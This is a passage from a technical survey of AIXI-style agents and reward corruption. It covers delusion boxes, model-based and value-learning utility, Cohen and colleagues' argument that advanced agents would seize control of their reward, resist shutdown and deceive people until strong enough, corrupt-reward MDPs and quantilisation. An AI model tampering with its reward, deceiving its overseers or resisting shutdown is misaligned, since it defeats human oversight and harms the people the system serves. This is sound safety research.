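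$T(h)$ is the number of simulations that have reached history $h$, and $T(ha)$ is the number that then took action $a$. Actions with few trials get a larger bonus, so the search keeps returning to every action but uses most of its simulations on the good ones. Beyond the stored part of the tree, it picks actions at random.

The agent learned small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man that shows the player only part of the board, without being given the rules. Two theorems come with it. The search theorem concerns the limit: for a fixed horizon, the estimated values converge to the correct ones for the agent's model as the number of simulations goes to infinity. The prediction theorem bounds the expected squared errors, added up over all steps, by

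$$\min_{\rho}\left\{\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho} + D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\right\}$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the models in the class, $w_\rho$ is a model's prior weight, and $D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$ measures how badly it predicts the true environment $\mu$ over those steps. If $\mu$ is itself a context tree with a weight of $2^{-20}$, the total error is at most 13.9, however long the agent runs.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

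A neural network can also learn to imitate the universal mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this in 2024 by training networks to predict data that universal machines generate from random programs. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the next symbol. If the training sequences come from a mixture $\xi$, then $\xi$'s own predictions achieve the lowest possible average loss. A network that reached this minimum would therefore predict as a Bayesian would, without applying Bayes's rule. Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models and treat training on internet text as universal compression with limited resources.

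The guarantee requires unlimited data, a large enough network and an optimizer that finds the minimum. Without these, a low average loss does not guarantee accurate predictions in rare environments. An environment with a weight of $2^{-40}$ appears in about one in a trillion training sequences, so a network can get it entirely wrong while barely raising its average loss. The exact mixture would learn that environment with a total squared error of at most 28.

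### What an approximation inherits

Suppose the optimal policy in some environment provably never switches off the smoke alarm. The agent normally earns a reward of 0.8 per step but earns nothing on a step it spends switching off the alarm, and the discount factor is 0.99. The optimal policy has a value of 0.8, and a policy that switches off the alarm once has a value of $0.8 - 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.792$. With ε = 0.01, both policies are ε-optimal. If the staff keep switching the alarm back on, a policy that switches it off every 200 steps forever is also ε-optimal, because its total discounted loss never exceeds 0.0093.

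An irreversible harm can also reduce discounted reward by less than ε. Suppose a single action ensures that all reward ends 460 steps later. The loss, discounted to the time of the action, is $0.8 \times 0.99^{460}$, or about 0.0079. As in any other trap, the agent counts as optimal from then on.

A safety theorem still holds for approximately optimal agents if it comes with a margin. If every violation lowers the agent's expected value by at least $c$, measured when the agent commits it, a deterministic ε-optimal policy with ε below $c$ never commits one. A randomized policy still can, with probability up to ε/$c$ at a given step. But proofs about exactly optimal policies usually require only that a violation lowers expected value by some positive amount, so they need not establish a margin. Predictions of bad behaviour have the same weakness, since an ε-optimal agent may pass up a harmful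 action that would gain it less than ε.

Being close to AIXI at the start guarantees even less. Leike proved that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected reward, measured from the first step and averaged over all environments. One such policy follows a stored table of AIXI's actions for a fixed number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, a table for the first 459 steps is enough, and the policy can do anything afterwards.

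Guarantees that hold only in the limit have a different defect, which is that they don't constrain what an approximation does at any given moment. Leike and Hutter describe a universal machine on which any AIXI within 1/9 of optimal solves the halting problem. After a signal that names program n, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. A limit-computable approximation eventually settles on the right choice, but no program can compute in advance how long that takes, because waiting that long and checking the choice would then reveal whether program n halts.

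An agent can be especially slow to become confident in statements about the whole future, which safety often requires. Ebtekar and Cohen cite an earlier result that an agent with Solomonoff's prior may gain confidence in the statement "all future rewards will be non-negative" more slowly than any computable function. Confidence about the near future typically comes much sooner, and they use this to prove a bound with an explicit rate for their own agent. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a worst imagined reward of −10 and a weight of $2^{-100}$ on the true environment, one term of the bound is about $7 \times 10^{11}$. The quantity being bounded can grow by at most 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative for the first several hundred billion steps.

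Approximations that run fast enough to be useful generally consider fewer environments, and this gives up realizability. For example, a context-tree agent with depth $D$ may face an environment that sometimes repeats a coin toss from more than $D$ bits earlier. The last $D$ bits contain no information about the toss, so even the best tree treats the repeated bit as noise and gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. Each repeated bit adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the bound of Veness and colleagues, so a thousand of them add about 693, and the bound keeps growing. If an action causes harm after a similarly long delay, the agent can't learn the connection.

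A small search budget can also make an agent look safe. In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, an agent that planned six steps ahead searched a grid for reward as intended until it came within six steps of a tile that would let it modify itself. It then went straight to the tile. An observer who had seen only the earlier behavior would have misjudged what a longer search would find.

### AIXI as a guide to real systems

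Part of the case for still studying AIXI is that it can reveal flaws that more computation would not fix, since they remain even when computation is unlimited. AIXI also sets an upper limit on performance, because no agent can expect more reward under the same prior. Genewein and colleagues compare its role to that of thermodynamics, which does not include instructions for building a modern engine. They also argue that a strong predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and that large pretrained models with added planning would therefore roughly resemble it.

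A more specific argument is based on the simplicity bias of large networks. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data but disagree about new cases. Ebtekar and Cohen cite three recent papers for the claim that trained networks tend to learn simple solutions. The universal prior formalizes the same preference for simplicity. So a large network's expectations in an unfamiliar situation may resemble AIXI's, and AIXI's behaviour there may be a fair model of what an advanced agent would do.

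What counts as "simple" for a network depends on its architecture and training method, while for a universal machine it depends on the programming language. Dogmatic priors show that two agents can both favour short programs and still behave in opposite ways. The network's prior and the universal prior would therefore have to agree specifically about the environments that matter for safety, and a measured preference for simple functions does not establish that. The argument also covers only prediction. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models trained with reinforcement learning plan implicitly, and they call the overall case for a link between AIXI and current methods "neither complete nor conclusive".

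On this evidence, AIXI is more useful for finding possible failures than for ruling them out. If AIXI fails for a reason that does not depend on its exact prior or unlimited search, it makes sense to test a trained network for the same failure. A proof that AIXI behaves well is a poor reason to skip that test, unless the proof tolerates errors as large as the network's and still holds when the true environment is missing from the model class.

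## Agents that can falsify their own inputs

AIXI maximizes the reward signal it receives. That signal measures what the designers want only if nothing alters it on the way, and in the basic model nothing can. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents a way to alter the signal and asked which kinds would use it.

### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent directly change its own observations. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which contains the agent's task, and a box between the inner environment and the agent. Each action combines an ordinary action on the inner environment with a program $d_t$ for the box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged.

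The agent does not know in advance that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to assign the box's existence a probability $P(DB)$ high enough for their argument. They compare four agents that all plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they maximize and how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent adds up its rewards, each between 0 and 1, over a fixed number of steps. If the box exists, the agent can set every reward to 1, so planning to use it is worth at least $P(DB)$ per step, even if a failed attempt earns nothing. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward that the agent expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. If there is no box, the reward is at most 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$, and the agent uses the box at the latest when

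$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)\,(1-\bar r), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For $\bar r = 0.5$ the threshold is 2/3. It rises toward 1 as $\bar r$ does, since an agent that already earns nearly the maximum has little to gain by switching. The bounds are deliberately pessimistic about the box, so the agent may switch below this threshold. If it expected 0.5 per step from honest work whether or not a box existed, it would switch at a probability of 1/2. After switching, the agent has to falsify only its reward and can leave its other observations intact, so it still sees the world clearly.

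The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 only once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose actually reaching the goal takes 10 steps, but the box can fake observations of success in 3. Using the box then has an expected value of at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-3}$, compared with $2^{-10}$ for actually reaching the goal, so the agent uses the box once $P(DB)$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 per cent. This agent needs far less confidence than the reward-seeker in the example above, because the box saves seven steps, each of which would halve the value.

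The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight on environments, so an agent makes roughly $-\log_2 w$ errors before it believes a hypothesis with prior weight $w$. If all environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/8 and the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$, the agent needs about 3 errors to conclude that there is a box and about 100 to identify the true environment. Long before it identifies the true environment, it will have programmed the box to output something predictable. Programming the box blinds the prediction-seeker and the goal-seeker, but not the reward-seeker.

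The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, evaluated only at one distant future step, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that fit the history $h$. The agent wrote the box's program, so a fixed output from the box gives it no new information about the inner environment. With the weights above, such output can never bring $\rho(h)$ below 1/8, while real observations can bring it down toward $2^{-100}$. The other three agents seek observations with a particular content, which the box can supply, but the knowledge-seeking agent needs observations that depend on facts it doesn't know, so it has to leave the channel open.

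Ring and Orseau rightly call these results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker claims only that a variant that plans with full knowledge of the true environment will not use the box consistently, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also assume that the agents come to believe in the box, although AIXI can stop exploring before it finds one. However, a definite claim about AIXI needs a condition on its beliefs, and the threshold for the reward-seeker is such a condition. If the agent's beliefs meet it, the conclusion follows for any prior.

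### Agents that seek only knowledge

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that a knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. The agent is optimal with respect to its own objective, which is solely to explore, so no satisfactory reward leads it to stop exploring.

The original design assumes a deterministic world. Aslanides describes two versions that seek percepts to which the mixture $\xi$ gives low probability, with utility $-\xi(e)$ or $-\log \xi(e)$. Improbable percepts are informative in a deterministic world, but a fair coin gives one bit of surprise at every toss and never becomes predictable. Leike and Hutter note that noise distracts such an agent from working out which environment it is in. The agent would keep using a delusion box with a source of random bits, since it could fill its sensors with noise forever.

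*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaces surprise with information gain, the amount by which a percept shifts the agent's weights on environments. If every remaining hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/2, a coin toss doesn't shift the weights, so the agent places no value on it. The paper shows that the new agent does not treat noise as information and avoids inescapable traps.

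Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is hard to accept as a safety proposal. Orseau counts it as an advantage that the agent needs no teacher, but this also means that nobody can assign it a task. Its objective also gives no weight to people, so the agent would value an experiment that destroys the laboratory if the experiment revealed enough.

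### Utility defined on a model of the world

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed keeping the agent's task but defining its utility on the state of its learned model of the world instead of on its observations. Such an agent playing chess might consider pasting a picture of a won game over its camera. Its model predicts that the camera will show a win but the real game will still be lost. The agent gains nothing from the picture because its utility depends on the predicted state of the real board.

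Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the problem to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. Hibbard considers the delusion box a precise analogy for a reward-seeking agent, and compares the solution to Hibbard's own reason for not taking methamphetamine. Hibbard can foresee that addiction would destroy any concern for health and family, and judges that future by present concerns. The proposal requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, has simpler problems than wireheading.

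A formal version came from Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They divide a state $s$ into an inner state $\check s$, such as the chess board, and a delusion $d_s$, the current distortion of the reward signal. If the utility depends only on the inner state, then the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check s} B(\check s \mid a)\,u(\check s)$$

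where $B$ is the agent's belief about what its actions lead to. The delusion has dropped out, so the agent has no incentive to produce one. If the delusion can change the utility by at most ε, the formula holds to within ε.

The proof takes only three lines because the result follows almost directly from the assumption. Defining utility on states is not enough to prevent wireheading, since the state includes the reward sensor's reading, and a utility function that assigns high utility to high readings directly rewards wireheading. The designers must therefore define utility on the part of the agent's learned model that represents the chess board, not the part that represents the sensor. Everitt and Hutter point out that this may be very hard if the model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can interpret.

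### Learning the utility function from rewards

To spare designers this work, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It starts with a prior $C(u)$ over candidate functions. After it observes reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the candidates with $u(s) = r$ and rescales their probabilities. The value of an action is the utility that the agent expects to assign to the outcome after this update:

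$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\sum_{r} B(r\mid s)\Big[\sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\Big]$$

On its own, this does not prevent wireheading, because every candidate utility function left after the update gives the state a utility of exactly $r$, so the formula reduces to expected reward.

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent has two candidate utility functions. The first, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a lost game, and the second, with probability 1/3, assigns it +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward signal to 1. Only the second function fits a reward of 1 for a lost game, so the agent would become certain that its goal was to lose. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter warn that agents that learn from human actions or advice can corrupt their evidence in the same way.

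Their remedy is a constraint on beliefs. An action is permitted only if, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent will observe $r$ in that state, and the right side is the probability, according to the candidates, that $r$ is the correct reward for that state. In the lost game with the jammed signal, the agent is certain it will observe a reward of 1, but the probability that 1 is the correct reward is only 1/3. The constraint therefore forbids the action, without anyone having to list the actions that count as wireheading.

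The theorem states that for permitted actions the value becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The proof averages the updated belief $C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)/C(r\mid s)$ over the rewards the agent expects, weighted by $B(r\mid s)$. The factors $B(r\mid s)$ and $C(r\mid s)$ cancel, and what remains sums to the prior $C(u)$. The agent therefore cannot plan to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction. It can still learn from the reward it actually receives, much as a person learns that there is milk by seeing it in the refrigerator, not by deciding to open the door. In the chess example, losing honestly is now worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

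Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of 5 inner states with one of 4 conditions of the reward signal: intact, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The agent could move to any state. An ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state with the signal stuck at 3. The constrained agent worked out the prior over 10 candidate utility functions from two states that the experimenters knew to be free of delusion. Under most settings, it could then choose only states with an intact signal. The experiment confirms the algebra, but the designers still have to provide some states in which they are sure the signal is accurate.

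The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, whereas later work on corrupted reward in MDPs deals with agents that act repeatedly. It also assumes that at least one action is permitted. This is a strong assumption because the equation must hold in every state to which the agent assigns nonzero probability, so a cautious agent that never rules out a jammed sensor would find every action forbidden. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the equation could hold only on average over states, or only approximately, but leave both questions open. Removing the incentive to falsify the signal also does not prevent the agent from falsifying it by accident. An action that leads to the neutral position and jams the signal at 0 is permitted, because both candidates assign 0 to that position.

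The constraint also allows the candidates to include a function that values the reported reward itself. Such a function fits every reward the agent will observe, genuine or falsified, so no evidence can eliminate it. Everitt and Hutter hope that its prior weight is small enough not to matter.

### Would an advanced agent interfere with its reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an agent's ability to falsify its own inputs would matter. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's whole past equally well: reward equals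 the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent could test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Since the reward does come through the camera, an agent that runs this test learns to care about what the camera sees.

Cohen and his co-authors consider each of the argument's six premises likely but not certain. If the premises were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 53 per cent.

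1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Lasting control over the delivery of reward is possible for an agent with enough options.
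6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that control.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen defends the premise about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays one new video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what earns points. Critics such as Alex Turner reply that training with rewards need not produce a system that pursues reward. Their objection concerns trained networks rather than agents designed to maximize reward. Cohen answers that a system that learns its goal as it goes must treat some observation as evidence of success, even if only the score on the screen, and that it can tamper with that observation.

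Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that does not satisfy the premise of rational planning, but doubts that anyone would build such an agent by accident.

The premise about bias is the easiest to dispute. Cohen concedes that it fails for a program that has only played chess. For that program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates chess, and reward comes from its memory". An agent that does useful work in the physical world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to its model.

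The bias needed to deter an agent from running the test depends on its horizon and on how much reward it must give up. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step, could earn 1 if it controlled the camera, and must give up one step's reward to run the test but nothing to take control afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, control adds about 20 units of reward, so the test is worthwhile if the camera hypothesis has a probability above 4 per cent. With a factor of 0.999, the threshold is 0.4 per cent. If the weights follow program length, the agent runs the test when the camera hypothesis takes at most 4 extra bits for a factor of 0.99, or 7 for 0.999. Twenty extra bits would deter any agent with a horizon shorter than about four million steps, unless the test required giving up much less reward. So the bias need not be enormous, but nobody knows how to measure it in a real system, let alone set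 it.

One interviewer suggested holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that such rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the trainers would need a signal, such as a button, to tell the agent this. The camera hypothesis would then need only a small amendment, he said, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Each such exception makes the hypothesis slightly more complex, and Cohen would like to see research on whether enough of them could rule it out.

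Tests that sacrifice little reward are harder to find in a narrow world. For example, a chess program can hardly affect its operators through its moves. A short horizon also discourages testing. In the example above, an agent that counts only its next five rewards would use one on the test and could gain at most 0.8 from the other four, which equals the reward it gives up by testing. The test would therefore not be worth running unless the agent was already certain of the answer.

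The step from tampering to catastrophe relies on the last two premises. An interviewer objected that an agent clever enough to defend its camera against comets could more easily rewrite its own memory and leave the world alone. Cohen answered that people would then switch it off, so it would need to secure its reward against them as well. On this view, the agent can always use more energy to make losing its reward slightly less likely. Cohen's example is an agent that cuts the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million.

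That part of the argument requires an agent that values rewards over a million years. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one step per second, nearly all the weight falls within the first eight minutes, so a defence against comets is worthless to the agent. It might still paste a 1 over the camera, but it would gain almost nothing from preventing tomorrow's shutdown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the prospect of tampering later gives an agent with a long horizon a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now, so it may earn its rewards as intended until it is strong enough to seize them.

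The interviewers also doubted that an agent would succeed in taking over the world, since large groups of people have tried and failed, and other AI systems might guard against it. Cohen replied that guards built the same way would also take control of their rewards if they could. A more advanced agent could offer them permanent maximum reward for staying out of the way, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument does not apply to guards with short horizons, or to guards that do not learn their goals from a signal that someone else could falsify.

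## Learning from a corrupted reward signal

An agent can receive a false reward without planning to tamper with anything. Suppose a cleaning robot steps into the shower, the water short-circuits its reward sensor, and the sensor reports the highest possible reward for as long as the robot stands there. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and treats sensor faults, software bugs, badly specified rewards and deliberate tampering as a single problem. In each case, the agent must maximize the true reward but sees only a signal that may be wrong in some states.

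Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, is an ordinary finite MDP with two reward functions. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ of a state lies between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

$C_s$ maps every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works. Corruption is harder to deal with than noise because the agent observes the same false 1 on every visit to the shower, so averaging over visits doesn't help. The measure of success is regret, here the true reward the agent loses compared with a policy that knows the environment. Worst-case regret is the largest regret in any environment the agent might be facing.

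### Mirror images

The main negative result is a No Free Lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment $\mu$ with a mirror image $\mu^-$, where the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. This function undoes the flip and then applies the original corruption, so the observed reward is the same in both environments. The agent therefore has the same experiences and acts the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in $\mu$, it collects $t-G$ in $\mu^-$.

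Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy can collect in $\mu$. The most that a policy can collect in $\mu^-$ is then $t-m$, and the agent's two regrets add up to

$$(M-G) + \big[(t-m)-(t-G)\big] = M-m$$

The agent's own performance $G$ cancels, so the sum is the regret of the worst policy in $\mu$. The larger of the two terms is at least half their sum, which explains the factor of one half. Applying this bound to the environment with the largest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the theorem.

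For example, suppose a robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower and the kitchen, and its sensor shows a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either the sensor is right or it has the two rooms reversed. If the robot stays in the shower, its regret is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 50 in both cases, and no other behaviour has a lower worst-case regret.

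With more rooms, the worst-case regret is higher than the factor implies. If the sensor shows the same value in all $n$ rooms, the robot spends at most $1/n$ of its time in at least one of them, and that may be the only room with true reward. Its average regret is then at least $1-1/n$, ignoring travel time. A robot that divides its time evenly among the rooms never does worse than this, which fits Everitt and colleagues' conclusion that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption.

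The argument also applies to a current method of training language models, in which a program called a verifier rewards answers that pass its checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) compares a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier accepts the same answers in both, so the complete training record has the same distribution, and no monitor that relies only on the record can distinguish the two worlds. Even if a monitor is given the information that some accepted answers are wrong, its chance of mislabeling a given accepted answer is at least one half for some assignment of right and wrong answers consistent with the record.

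### Agents that aim at the true reward

An obvious response is to build an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and maximizes the expected true reward. Everitt and Hutter's chess agent of the previous year took this approach. Everitt and colleagues tested it under assumptions that make the problem much easier. They assumed that some states are known to be safe from corruption and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and that good states are common, in the sense that for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. For instance, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

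Under these assumptions, there are still classes of environments in which both the ordinary agent and the one that aims at the true reward suffer a worst-case regret per step of

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{risky}}|}$$

in the long run, where $|S_{\text{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states. Take ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent works out which state has the highest expected true reward and stays there. Say it is the one that shows 1. In one possible environment, this state's true reward is 0.1, the state that shows 0.1 is really worth 1, and the other eight readings are correct. Only two states are corrupt, and good states are as common as the assumption requires. The agent earns 0.1 per step forever when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 0.9. With 100 risky states it would be 0.99.

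The same construction applies if a different prior leads the agent to prefer a state that shows 0.7. The proof needs only a single preferred state, and all priors except some very uniform ones produce one. More experience doesn't help, because the agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, and nothing it sees elsewhere can contradict the false reading.

The theorem is about the worst environment in the class. If the agent's prior correctly treats such swaps as rare, the agent will do well on average. But in the shower and the boat race below, the false readings are in the states that look best, so an average over randomly placed errors would understate the danger.

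### Rewards observed from elsewhere

The agent could avoid this problem by learning about the shower while it is in the kitchen, for example by asking a person there. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In state $s$ the agent receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, or a blank if $s'$ is not observable from $s$. They assume that whether a report can be false depends only on the state in which the agent receives it. Reports received in a corrupt state may be false, and all others are true.

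In their example, there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent observes in both states that the rewards are (0, 1). These must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent observes only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be (0, 1), (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is. Only (1, 0) is impossible, because both states would have to be corrupt.

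The general theorem states that the agent can learn every state's true reward in finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- it can observe the reward from at least one safe state, or
- it can observe the reward from more than $2q$ states.

A report from a safe state is true by assumption. At most $q$ reports are false, so with more than $2q$ reports, the true ones form a majority. For $q = 3$, seven reports are enough, because at least four must be true. The two-state example has only $2q$ observers, but it works because their reports agree. If one had reported (0, 1) and the other (1, 1), the agent could not have told which was true.

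Once the true rewards are known, the task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the average regret of the agent that aims at the true reward goes to zero. The time bound in the proof is very loose because it relies on a random walk. For 100 states, 4 actions and an expected 10 steps between the most distant states, the bound is about $4\times10^{19}$ steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the theorem's conditions only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns values from stories could meet them, since it can hear a story about any state in many different places. An agent that receives careful human evaluations back in the laboratory could also meet them, if the laboratory is safe.

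Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, is a borderline case, since an action mostly tells the agent about nearby states. In one example the agent always perceives the person as trying to stay in a certain state, though the attempt works only half the time. Perhaps the person wants to stay and often fails, or perhaps the person is trying to leave, succeeds half the time, and the agent misreads the action. Both explanations predict the same observations, so an agent that considers misreading less likely will stay there forever, even though the person may be trying to leave.

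The theorem doesn't cover errors that don't depend on the agent's location. If a supervisor misjudges the shower, asking from seven rooms gives the same wrong answer each time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational or mistaken people need a different analysis. Researchers later adapted the idea to deep networks as decoupled approval.

### Choosing at random among good states

Quantilisation needs no extra feedback. The agent that aimed at the true reward failed because it committed to a single state, which could be corrupt. A quantilising agent instead chooses at random among many good options.

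In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed an agent that samples from the best-scoring fraction of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, instead of always choosing the best-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing the work, illustrates the problem with maximizing through an agent that is scored on the money it makes in the stock market and not on whether it causes a crash. If Taylor's agent samples from the top tenth, no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 10 times as high. The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is, and it weakens quickly with repetition. After ten separate decisions, a harmful sequence of actions could be $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution.

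The version for corrupt rewards first visits every state. It then picks one at random, with equal probability, from all states whose observed reward is at least a threshold $\delta$, and stays there. Under the assumption that good states are common, at least $(1-\delta)|S|$ of the $|S|$ states pass the threshold. At most $q$ of these are corrupt and may have a true reward of 0, while the rest have at least $\delta$. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

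$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

A high threshold improves the honest states in the sample but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives $(1-\delta)^2 = q/|S|$, so the best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$. At this threshold both factors equal $1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, and since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the average regret is at most

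$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

With one corrupt state out of 100, the threshold is 0.9 and the bound is $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$. If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, the agents that settle on the state with the highest observed reward can have regret close to 1.

Other kinds of randomness don't give this protection. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to the shower and one leads to a state whose reward is accurate and nearly as high. An agent that occasionally picks a random action will almost always land in the shower, whereas the quantilising agent picks each state half the time.

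In the boat race, an agent trained by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20 per cent more than a winning run but lost every race. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilising agent could give up about 20 per cent of its observed reward and sample from a large range of winning policies. This would require the general version of their agent, because a boat can't earn its score by staying in one state. The general version chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states. They call this version unsuitable for practical use because it has to estimate the value of every policy. With only 25 states and 5 actions, there are about $3\times10^{17}$ deterministic policies.

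They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. All other tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher estimated values.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
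|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and observed a reward of about 0.92. The quantilising agent did much better, but its results varied widely because each run depended on a single draw.

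One column doesn't fit the theory. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they select the same tiles and should give the same results. A random draw from these tiles should earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals are near these values, but with one goal and δ = 0.8, the value the formula gives for this grid, the agent earned only 0.049. Chance can't explain such a gap over 100 runs, so the program must have behaved differently from the agent in the theorem, perhaps by settling down before it found the goal. The theorem doesn't apply to this grid because good states are far too rare.

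### How much the assumptions carry

The formula for the threshold requires a value for $q$, which an agent that sees only rewards cannot determine. Suppose the designers assume one corrupt state in 100 and set the threshold to 0.9. If there are actually five, the guaranteed reward falls from 0.81 to 0.45, and if there are ten, it falls to zero. Overestimating $q$ weakens the guarantee less. A threshold chosen for ten corrupt states still guarantees 0.66 if there is only one.

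A small $q$ is also doubtful in the cases that matter most, where an agent takes lasting control of its reward signal. It is plausible for local faults, such as the shower, which counts as one state only if the sensor recovers when the robot leaves. If the sensor stays broken, its condition has to be part of the state, so a house with 100 rooms has 200 states, of which up to 100 are corrupt. The regret bound is then 0.91, and majority voting would need more than 200 observers, which is more than there are states.

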